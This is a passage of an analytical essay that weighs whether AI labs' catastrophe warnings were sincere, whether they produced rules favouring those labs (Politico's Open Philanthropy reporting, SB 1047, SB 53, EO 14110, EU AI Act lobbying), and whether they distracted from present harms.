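Alexander begins with experts who don't work for the leading labs. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, and Bengio began doing the same that year. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander also notes that Yann LeCun, the famous AI pioneer who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

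He then shows that the executives were worried before they had companies to promote. Amodei took part in a long written debate about superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. Altman made his remark about the greatest threat to humanity ten months before he started OpenAI. In 2014, before he had any AI business, Elon Musk said that AI developers were "summoning the demon".

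This is strong evidence against the idea that executives invented the fear to sell chatbots. Kokotajlo's case is especially persuasive because he risked a fortune to say what he thought. The survey is slightly weaker evidence than Alexander suggests. Katja Grace and her colleagues asked about extinction in several ways, and the share of researchers who saw at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the wording. The survey also shows only that many academics are worried, while Alexander claims they are as worried as people inside the companies.

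But sincere people can profit from what they say, and Alexander's evidence does little to rule that out. Seymour and Serazio had already conceded that the warnings were sincere. There was also something to gain from the warnings even early on. As Seymour points out, fear of what others might do with AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015. A belief that AI could end the world helped to raise money and recruit staff before there was any chatbot to sell.

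Alexander's evidence also doesn't help in judging Mythos, because it concerns a danger other than cyberattacks. His survey covered extinction and permanent disempowerment, and the quotations from 2013 to 2015 are about machines far more intelligent than people. A researcher could share those fears and think Mythos is a modest improvement on Opus 4.6, or dismiss them and still want to patch every computer because of Mythos.

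For cyberattacks, the counterparts of Alexander's unaffiliated experts disagree. The British testers and Epoch AI found a large advance in carrying out attacks. Schneier and Stenberg saw no great advance in finding flaws, and Khlaaf wanted a number that Anthropic had left out. Newport partly supported Alexander without meaning to when he argued that Mythos was old news because security researchers had been worrying about language models since the first ones reached consumers. If so, many people with no share in Anthropic had feared such a model for years before Anthropic had one to sell.

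## Did the warnings produce rules that favour the leading labs?

The warnings mostly did not produce rules that favour the leading labs. The licensing regime that critics feared in 2023 never became law in the United States, and the American rules that bound developers applied mainly to the largest ones. Several of those companies lobbied against such rules. They had more success keeping rules weak or voluntary, which can also be regulatory capture but is nearly the opposite of what most critics predicted.

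Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. This excludes good laws that companies lobbied for and bad laws that no company wanted. Under this definition, industry can capture policy through strict rules that keep rivals out of the market or through weak rules that spare companies trouble and expense. Evidence of one is often evidence against the other, since a company that lobbies to weaken a law is unlikely to be counting on it to exclude competitors.

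### How strict rules could keep rivals out

Some compliance costs hardly depend on a company's size. A developer with fifty employees and one with five thousand both need a lawyer to read the same statute, and testing a model for dangerous knowledge takes about as long for either. A large firm can spread these fixed costs over far more revenue.

Suppose a government requires developers of language models to run safety tests and file reports, which costs each developer $5 million a year (an invented figure). One version of the rule covers every developer, while another exempts models trained with less than a certain amount of computing, including all the models a small firm makes.

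| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | 0.05% | 25% |
| Cost as a share of revenue, smaller models exempt | 0.05% | Nothing |

If the rule applied to both firms, it could ruin the small one and barely affect the large one, but the exemption means that only the large firm pays. The small firm would have to start paying if it built a frontier model of its own. If training that model cost $200 million, though, the rule would add only $5 million, or 2.5%, and investors who can provide $200 million can probably provide another $5 million.

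An exemption based on computing weakens over time. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same model would cost $50 million to train four years later, and the $5 million would add 10% to that cost. An exemption based on a company's revenue lasts longer.

A licence can restrict competition more than a fee does, because an official decides whether a firm may enter the market, and a start-up may run out of money while it waits for an answer. The official also needs to understand the technology, and officials who recognise that they don't will look for expertise, which the dominant companies have. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says AI is unusually prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes fast, the companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

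Sincere and self-interested people can support the same rule without anyone lying. The standard account of how this happens is *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 essay by Bruce Yandle, an economist who had come to Washington in 1976 to review expensive regulations. He found, to his surprise, that people in the regulated industries were sometimes afraid he would get rid of the regulations. He compared this to the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported those laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more whiskey when the legal bars were shut. The bootleggers didn't need to argue for the laws in public because the Baptists were already making a better case. Regulators were content too, because the laws were easy to administer.

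The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in the summer of 2023, when he went on a podcast sponsored by his own firm and compared AI regulation to Prohibition (Fortune, 2023). The comparison is useful, but it doesn't discredit the AI campaigners, just as the Baptists may be right about drink whatever the bootleggers earn. It can also be tested, because Yandle's bootleggers wanted the Sunday law. If the leading labs were in their position, they should have supported the strict rules that campaigners proposed, or at least kept quiet while others did.

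History gives some reason to doubt that the warnings would produce rules favouring the leading labs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, and the threat of regulatory capture would support that argument. Yet it concedes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. It adds that large technology firms have more often exploited regulations that already existed.

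### The Politico investigation

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, by its reporter Brendan Bordelon. The network's main billionaire backers were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who finance the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists rank an AI catastrophe among the worst dangers the world faces.

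Bordelon found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had in effect created this nonprofit in 2022, setting aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay people who work in government. The three senators leading on AI for then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the hearings with Altman and Amodei, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked or had worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State and on two congressional committees important to AI legislation.

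Open Philanthropy was also paying for much of the research that Congress relied on. It gave the RAND Corporation $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May to study biosecurity, both to be spent at the discretion of RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded, had received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, got $5.2 million. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) put Open Philanthropy's total spending on preventing harm from future AI at more than $330 million, and reported that the Center for AI Safety had just registered its first federal lobbyist.

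This was more than a story about philanthropy because the foundation had close ties to two of the leading labs. In 2016 Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and in 2021 Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic. By the time of the article, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's four-member board, and Matheny had just joined the trust that Anthropic set up to help govern the company. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been Dario Amodei's roommate.

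Bordelon also found that Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist in the network, had promoted a licensing regime. In April 2023 Alstott emailed several people at the Omidyar Network, another philanthropic group, a detailed plan for licences that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff of both parties, that it was "not a RAND report", and that they should keep it off the public internet. In September he testified to a Senate panel about the dangers of AI, especially in biosecurity, and Senator Mitt Romney said such testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Matheny had also publicly recommended licensing.

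Deborah Raji, the researcher on algorithmic bias who had called extinction talk a distraction that June, told Bordelon she was worried that "there will only be a subset of companies positioned to accommodate a licensing regime" and that the regime would entrench them further. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, objected to the fellowships, arguing that fellows should not draft laws or educate lawmakers on subjects from which their backers might gain. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

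### The replies

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, responded to the charge of conflicting interests. He said that the $30 million for OpenAI was a grant for safety work, with no shares in return, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz did have one, but he promised to put any profit from it back into his philanthropy. RAND denied that any funder could influence its conclusions, and said Alstott had asked for discretion because his document was unfinished.

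Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, said that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct them to particular offices. Bordelon had found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that casts some doubt on the first claim. It said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect fellows to hold any particular view. Zwetsloot argued more persuasively that Congress had too few specialists of its own, which left it dependent on corporate lobbyists. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, noted that five of the largest technology companies had spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022.

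Levine argued the opposite of Raji, writing that rules for frontier models would impose "unique hurdles and costs" on already rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Start-ups and independent researchers, he wrote, would gain an advantage because their less dangerous systems would be exempt. Several experts disagreed, including Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written a White House blueprint for an AI bill of rights. He thought any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would put the companies already ahead in the best position.

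Levine and Raji were probably thinking of different rivals. A rule that covers only frontier models costs nothing for a start-up that makes a modest model for hospitals, as in the last row of the invented example. For a company trying to reach the frontier, the rule is another obstacle, and if it requires a licence, an official can stop the company completely. Levine's argument works well for reporting and testing duties with a high threshold, but less well for the licences that Altman, Alstott and Matheny had recommended.

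The labs didn't agree about licences either. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, tweeted in June 2023 that he opposed them because licensing "looks like picking winners". That counts against a joint plan, but it is weaker evidence about Anthropic than it appears, because a month later Amodei asked the Senate to require that new models pass safety tests before release. A rule that bans every model that fails a test is close to a licence.

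Bordelon showed convincingly that people worried about catastrophic risk had money, access and friends at two leading labs. He did not identify a provision that any fellow had written to help those labs. It is also not obvious that the money led to alarm about weapons. Eight months after RAND received the biosecurity grant, it published the Mouton study, which found that chatbots gave no measurable help in planning a biological attack.

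### What became of licensing

Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, his Republican counterpart on the subcommittee, had included licences in a legislative framework that September. Congress never enacted it, and by 2025 Altman himself had turned against the idea.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed less than three weeks after Bordelon's article, was the nearest thing to a federal rule on frontier models. It required companies to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetical operations and to share the results of their safety tests, but not to ask permission. Outside estimates put GPT-4 well below that threshold. The duty therefore applied to the next generation of models, which only a handful of very rich companies could afford to build, and was the sort of rule Levine had described.

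The order set a second threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The bioweapon warnings plainly influenced this threshold, which could have applied to university laboratories and small biotechnology firms. But those groups were hardly competing with ChatGPT, so burdening them would have done little for OpenAI. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

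### OpenAI in Brussels

When Altman asked Congress for stricter regulation, OpenAI had already asked for lighter regulation in Europe. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) obtained European Commission records of the company's dealings with officials working on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The Act places its heaviest duties, including human oversight and traceability, on systems it classes as "high risk". In a seven-page paper of September 2022, OpenAI argued that its general-purpose models should not automatically be classed as high risk. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote.

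OpenAI asked officials to drop an amendment covering any system whose output people might mistake for a human's work. It also asked for exceptions in education and employment, so that using AI to draft exam questions or job descriptions would not count as high risk. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and placed a shorter list of duties on the makers of large general models. It also included an added exemption that, according to Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now, "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights.

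OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested its views, and that it supported the EU's aim of safe AI. Microsoft and Google had been lobbying for much the same changes, so nobody can say how much difference OpenAI's paper made. Those two larger companies wanted the strictest duties to fall on whoever applied AI to a high-risk purpose, and Perrigo points out that such businesses are often smaller than the companies that build the models. Applied to the invented example, this would exempt the large firm and make each of its small customers pay the $5 million.

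The weapons warnings played almost no part in this. OpenAI wrote its paper two months before it released ChatGPT. At a meeting with officials in March 2023, the month it published its red team's findings on weapons, OpenAI mentioned dangerous substances only to reassure the officials that it could adjust a model's instructions so that the model refused to explain how to make such substances.

New companies can try to shape the rules in their own favour as readily as dominant ones. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the Act that would have exempted the company.

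### California's first attempt

The clearest test of the theory was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the most powerful models adopt safety plans and answer in court for certain disasters. These included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so the bill would have written the weapons warnings of 2023 almost directly into law. It covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train.

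If the leading labs had issued those warnings to get such a law, they should have welcomed it. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that regulation of this kind belonged to the federal government. Google and Meta opposed it as well. Anthropic at first asked for substantial changes, including the removal of penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of them, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, without quite endorsing the bill. (Elon Musk, who owns a competing lab, was among its other supporters.)

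Opponents argued that the bill would hurt smaller companies despite the threshold. Many start-ups build on models that Meta gives away, and they feared that Meta would stop releasing them if it could be held liable for what others did with them. This is a serious version of the capture worry, since the leading closed labs would have gained customers if free models disappeared. But Meta was one of the richest companies in the world, and OpenAI and Google, the closed labs that stood to gain, also opposed the bill.

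Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, arguing in part that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. In effect, he was objecting to the exemption that protected small developers.

### Sacks's accusation

A year later, California passed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols for frontier models. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Anthropic was the only major lab to support it.

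On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". The immediate provocation was an essay in which Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

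The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. A week later, Amodei published a longer answer. He wrote that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had supported this exemption and proposed an early version of it. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company would gain nothing by harming them.

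The exemption for start-ups is a good answer to the charge about SB 53, because a company that wanted to crush them would be unlikely to propose it. The statute does require some basic disclosures from smaller developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, but few start-ups can afford to do that. The point about customers is weaker, because a company can value the start-ups that buy its model and still want fewer that build their own.

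Sacks also argued more broadly that state regulation produces a "patchwork", which is a reasonable worry because of fixed costs. If twenty states each adopted a different version of the invented $5 million rule, with no exemptions, compliance would cost each firm $100 million. That is 1% of the large firm's revenue and five times the small firm's. Anthropic would have caused this only if it were responsible for laws without such exemptions in many states, and Sacks offered no evidence of that in his post.

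A congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that a large company may ask the government to write its existing practices into law, because it then has nothing new to pay for while its competitors have to catch up. Anthropic had been publishing its safety protocol since 2023, so complying with SB 53 cost it little. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had also published similar documents before the law passed, so it could not have put them at much of a disadvantage. Capture also requires that a rule go against the public interest, and it's hard to see how this one would do so if it forced a careless developer to write down how it would prevent a catastrophe.

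Nearly everyone who joined the quarrel had something at stake. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", was a partner at a firm that had invested in it. Musk, who sided with Sacks, owned xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Wei and colleagues had already questioned the sincerity of companies and investors who accuse others of regulatory capture when it suits them, citing Andreessen and Yann LeCun among their examples.

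### Weak and voluntary rules

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy specialists from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom then worked for a company that built general-purpose models. Most feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of those three were doubtful. One said that developers were not yet trying to protect a market because they had yet to turn their products into successful businesses. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

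In 15 of the 17 interviews, interviewees described agenda-setting, in which companies shape what policymakers see as the problem and which solutions they consider possible. One interviewee thought that Anthropic's published safety policy and the White House commitments of July 2023 "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private. Even so, most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American policy. There is reason for some caution about a finding that makes licences seem less dangerous, because the sample is small and the lead author was a fellow at RAND, one of the institutions in Bordelon's article.

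Scholars with no such connection reached a similar result. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined 100 articles published around the negotiations on the EU AI Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate influence. In the two most common kinds, companies tried to control how people talked about regulation, and evaded existing laws or interpreted them in contested ways. The dominant message in the first kind was that regulation stifles innovation. The method can't show how often this influence changed a law, and the count depends on what journalists chose to cover. But these scholars are severe critics of the industry, and the message they found most often was that rules were unnecessary, which fear of AI would have done little to support.

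Federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, became the main dispute about weak rules in 2025. The Trump administration backed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, with no comparable national rules to replace the states' own. Nolan reports that Anthropic repeatedly opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill that July, and in December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Such a ban would help start-ups as well as the leading labs, which is partly why venture capitalists liked it. It would also have prevented SB 53, the one American law of the period that a leading lab had openly supported.

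The states went ahead with their own laws anyway. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both focus on large developers. At the federal level, companies made voluntary commitments instead. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which the companies would police themselves with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force.

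An unenforceable promise does not keep competitors out of the market, but it could still be the weaker kind of capture if it persuades Congress that legislation is unnecessary. Meredith Whittaker came fairly close to predicting this in 2023, when she said that the companies would help design a regulator and then undermine it, although Congress did not create one.

### Open models

Strict rules could still favour the leading labs by restricting open-weight models, whose developers publish the files that let anyone run and modify them. These models are often the cheapest alternative to buying from OpenAI or Anthropic. Capital Brief reports that Amodei, responding to an open letter defending open-weight models, denied wanting to ban them. He proposed mandatory safety testing for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed".

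Whether a single test for all developers is neutral depends largely on how officials design it. Anthropic can keep a dangerous capability behind filters, watch for customers who try to get around them, and pass a test that takes those safeguards into account. The developer of an open model cannot filter or monitor its use once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its trained refusals. A test that counts safeguards might therefore ban open models while leaving closed ones on sale, even if both contained the same biological knowledge.

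Such a rule would be very good for Anthropic's business. It might also be the right policy, because a capable open model without safeguards would be more useful to someone planning an attack. Whether the rule would amount to regulatory capture depends on how much help the models give, which Hong's trial tested only for novices using the chatbots of mid-2025.

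## Did the warnings crowd out bias, labour and surveillance?

There is little evidence that the warnings made people neglect bias, labour exploitation or surveillance in 2023 and 2024. Surveys, grants and early policy mostly show that interest in present harms held steady or grew. The critics have a stronger case in early 2025, when the British and American governments dropped work on bias and kept work on weapons. However, the change of president in Washington explains much of that shift better than the warnings do.

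### What the distraction thesis requires

The distraction thesis depends on three claims. The first is that a group such as the public, a foundation or a legislature has limited attention or money to give to AI. The second is that warnings about catastrophe lead the group to give more of it to catastrophic risks. The third is that present harms then get less than they would have without the warnings.

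All three claims have to hold for the same group. If newspaper readers tire of AI stories while a foundation's budget is growing, a shift in what they read is not evidence about the foundation's grants.

The claim about loss is the easiest to get wrong, because a smaller share can still be a larger amount. Suppose a legislature held ten hearings on AI one year, eight of them on present harms. The next year, after a wave of alarm, it held 30, of which 15 were on present harms. Their share fell from 80% to 50%, but their number nearly doubled. Neither figure settles the question, since the release of ChatGPT might have led to 20 hearings without any alarm, 16 of them on present harms. In that case the alarm cost present harms one hearing. (All these numbers are invented.)

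The worry that AI warnings crowd out bias, labour and surveillance is older than the warnings of 2023. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo raised a version of it in *Nature* in 2016. One of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that stories about superintelligence are easy to tell, but that this doesn't make them a guide to where the greatest risk lies.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, made the most concrete version of this argument. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he described a sense that Congress gives a technology "one shot" and then loses interest. If he was right, using that shot on bioweapons would leave no chance to address biased hiring software. A spokesman for the RAND Corporation replied that analysts "can, and should" discuss catastrophic risks and other effects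 of AI at the same time. Both could be right, because a think tank can hire analysts more easily than Congress can add days to its calendar.

### Five headlines about doom

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the crowding-out thesis on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, balanced the samples by gender and ideology, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

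One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so the groups saw different content in the same tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

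People who read the doom headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. They also rated it as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though the June increase in present-harm ratings could easily be due to chance. In June, participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

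One result favours the critics. In May, people who had read the doom headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). When they asked again in June, they found a rise of 0.11 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

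A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true June effect between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. That rules out a large loss of concern in the June sample but doesn't explain the May result. Hoes's summary in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* is more careful than the title of her article. She said that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

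The experiments also let participants worry about everything at once, because they rated each danger separately and a higher score for one did not require a lower score for another. The crowding-out thesis is about what happens when people have to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in the first two studies, which comes closer to a choice, but they base their argument on the ratings. They also measured opinion after a single exposure to five headlines, while the critics were complaining about months of coverage.

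Other research suggests that extinction warnings do not hold the public's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for a foundation, a campaign agency and a think tank, argue that such warnings have not produced sustained public action. They write that people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to picture. Concern rises more when messages are about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. If they are right, the second claim in the distraction thesis is doubtful for the general public, because warnings that people avoid thinking about can't take up much of their attention.

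However, a senator may react differently from a survey participant. Testimony on AI and biosecurity had frightened Mitt Romney, who could vote on the Senate's response. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats the Zurich experiments as evidence only against distraction in individual minds. It leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

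### Searches, followers and grants

In late 2023, Grunewald made the main attempt to check the distraction thesis without a survey. Grunewald had noticed that people on both sides kept making confident claims about distraction without looking for evidence, and examined new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and the history of environmentalism. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) relies heavily on this work.

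On policy, Grunewald pointed to President Biden's executive order, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as weapons, and to a series of bipartisan bills in Congress on subjects such as workers' rights, privacy and deepfakes. The bills are weaker evidence than they sound, since they are easy to introduce and most never become law. The Bletchley Park summit fits the crowding-out thesis better, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers had said beforehand that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation.

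Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose after the extinction warnings of spring 2023, as did searches for most of the critics and research institutes that Grunewald tracked. Grunewald used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. In the model, interest in existential risk increased searches for Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. It reduced searches for copyright by about 0.3 standard deviations, a moderate amount. Grunewald named copyright as the one possible exception to the reassuring results, but the estimate for "AI ethics" was also negative, at about −0.1, and its margin of error excluded zero. The estimates depend on the assumption that no hidden factor influenced both kinds of search, which Grunewald admitted was untrue.

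Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan all gained Twitter followers faster around the time of the warnings. But they were in the news then for attacking the warnings, so some of their new followers may have been interested in that dispute rather than in biased software.

The grants are more informative, because foundations have to spend money on them. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Ford's support for Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms. Some of them may have been responding to the alarm, in which case it increased the critics' funding.

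But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so awards made in August 2023 may have been decided before the warnings. The figures also can't show how much Ford would have given without the talk of extinction. Open Philanthropy alone had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on future AI risks, so organisations working on present harms could grow quickly and still have far less money than the people competing with them for attention.

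The comparison with environmentalism is weak evidence either way. The history of rich countries doesn't show whether, as a critic might expect, concern about climate change distracts people from air pollution, which kills people now, because those countries mostly brought air pollution under control before they took up climate change. Grunewald did not claim otherwise.

This evidence has the same problem as the invented hearings, because nobody can observe 2023 without the warnings, and ChatGPT increased interest in everything connected with AI. Grunewald's data also end that year, and the search terms cover bias much better than labour or surveillance. None concerned the people who filter toxic text for chatbots, or police use of AI. Grunewald worked in AI governance and disclosed being closer to the side that worries about existential risk. Still, if the warnings had caused a sharp loss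 of interest or funding in their first six months, these figures should show some sign of it, and they show none except for copyright and perhaps "AI ethics".

### Is attention a fixed quantity?

Swoboda and colleagues set out the thesis as a formal argument. On their account, critics believe that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. Critics then infer that these effects distract from current harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from current harms.

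The objections to the crowding-out charge are most convincing about causes. Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both that growth and the alarm. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have also dominated debates about regulation, usually by playing down the risks. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, which are present harms, but vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophic risks.

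They have less to say about scarcity. They write that attention and resources are "not always zero-sum", which is true, but a critic needs only one important case where they are zero-sum. Their list of four effects also omits Venkatasubramanian's starting premise, that Congress has little time. They do concede that some trade-offs are possible. For example, a developer worried about bias might focus on removing prejudice from the training data, which might do nothing to prevent an extinction.

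They call the thesis "largely unsupported". That verdict is fair for 2023 and 2024, but much of it rests on Grunewald's evidence, so it adds less than a separate study would. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter that the critics attacked.

### The contents of Executive Order 14110

Biden's executive order allows a rough comparison because it assigned work on nearly every AI harm. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts 150 requirements in it. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) runs to 36 pages. The section on safety and security fills about eight of them, about the same as the sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy combined.

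| Subject | Approximate length | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 8 pages, including 2 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Compulsory reports from developers of the largest models; screening of orders for synthetic DNA; labels for AI-made content |
| Workers | 1 page | Reports on lost jobs; best practices for employers |
| Civil rights | 3 pages | Enforcement of existing law; a report on AI in policing and the courts; guidance on hiring, housing and benefits |
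| Consumers, patients, passengers and students | 3 pages | Plans for health, transport and education; encouragement to regulators |
| Privacy | 1 page | A review of personal data that agencies buy; research on protective technology |

Length is a crude measure because some provisions bind companies while others only encourage regulators to act. The order's security provisions had more legal force than its provisions for workers. It used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make developers of the largest models report to the government. For workers, it told the Labor Department to write "principles and best practices", which other agencies would then consider encouraging.

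The difference in force is smaller than this suggests. Employers and landlords already had to obey laws against discrimination, and the guidance would explain how those laws applied to software. The order also required the White House budget office to set minimum standards for federal agencies whose AI affected people's rights. Each agency would have to check for discrimination, tell people when the agency was using AI, and let anyone harmed by a decision reach a human.

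A list in the order's security section gives the critics better support. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its guidance on testing, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run of whether a model could help with biological weapons, hack, influence events or replicate itself. The list left out bias, although the order's definition of red-teaming included looking for discriminatory outputs.

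The order called for a report from the attorney general covering police surveillance and software that predicts crime. But it exempted data used for national security from the review of personal information that agencies buy, and AI in national security systems from the new standards for agencies. Treating AI mainly as a security matter could exempt more surveillance from such rules. Exemptions like these are routine in American law, though, and nothing in the order's text connects them with the weapons warnings.

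The order is hard to reconcile with the claim that catastrophe had pushed every other issue off the agenda. But it is a poor test of Venkatasubramanian's version, because a president can assign work to the Labor Department and the Energy Department at the same time, while Congress has to take up issues one by one.

### Did Congress spend its one shot?

The most prominent AI measure Congress passed, the Take It Down Act of 2025, addressed a present harm, the posting of intimate images without the subject's consent, including fake ones made with AI. Congress passed no licensing regime or other law on frontier models, so if it had only one chance to regulate AI, it did not use it on catastrophic risk.

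A critic could reply that talk of catastrophe wasted Congress's time without producing a law. That is possible, but Congress had failed for years before ChatGPT to pass a general privacy law or a law on discriminatory algorithms, so its failure afterwards needs no new explanation. To support this claim, the critic would have to count committee hearings, witnesses and staff hours by subject, before and after the spring of 2023.

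### The British institute drops bias

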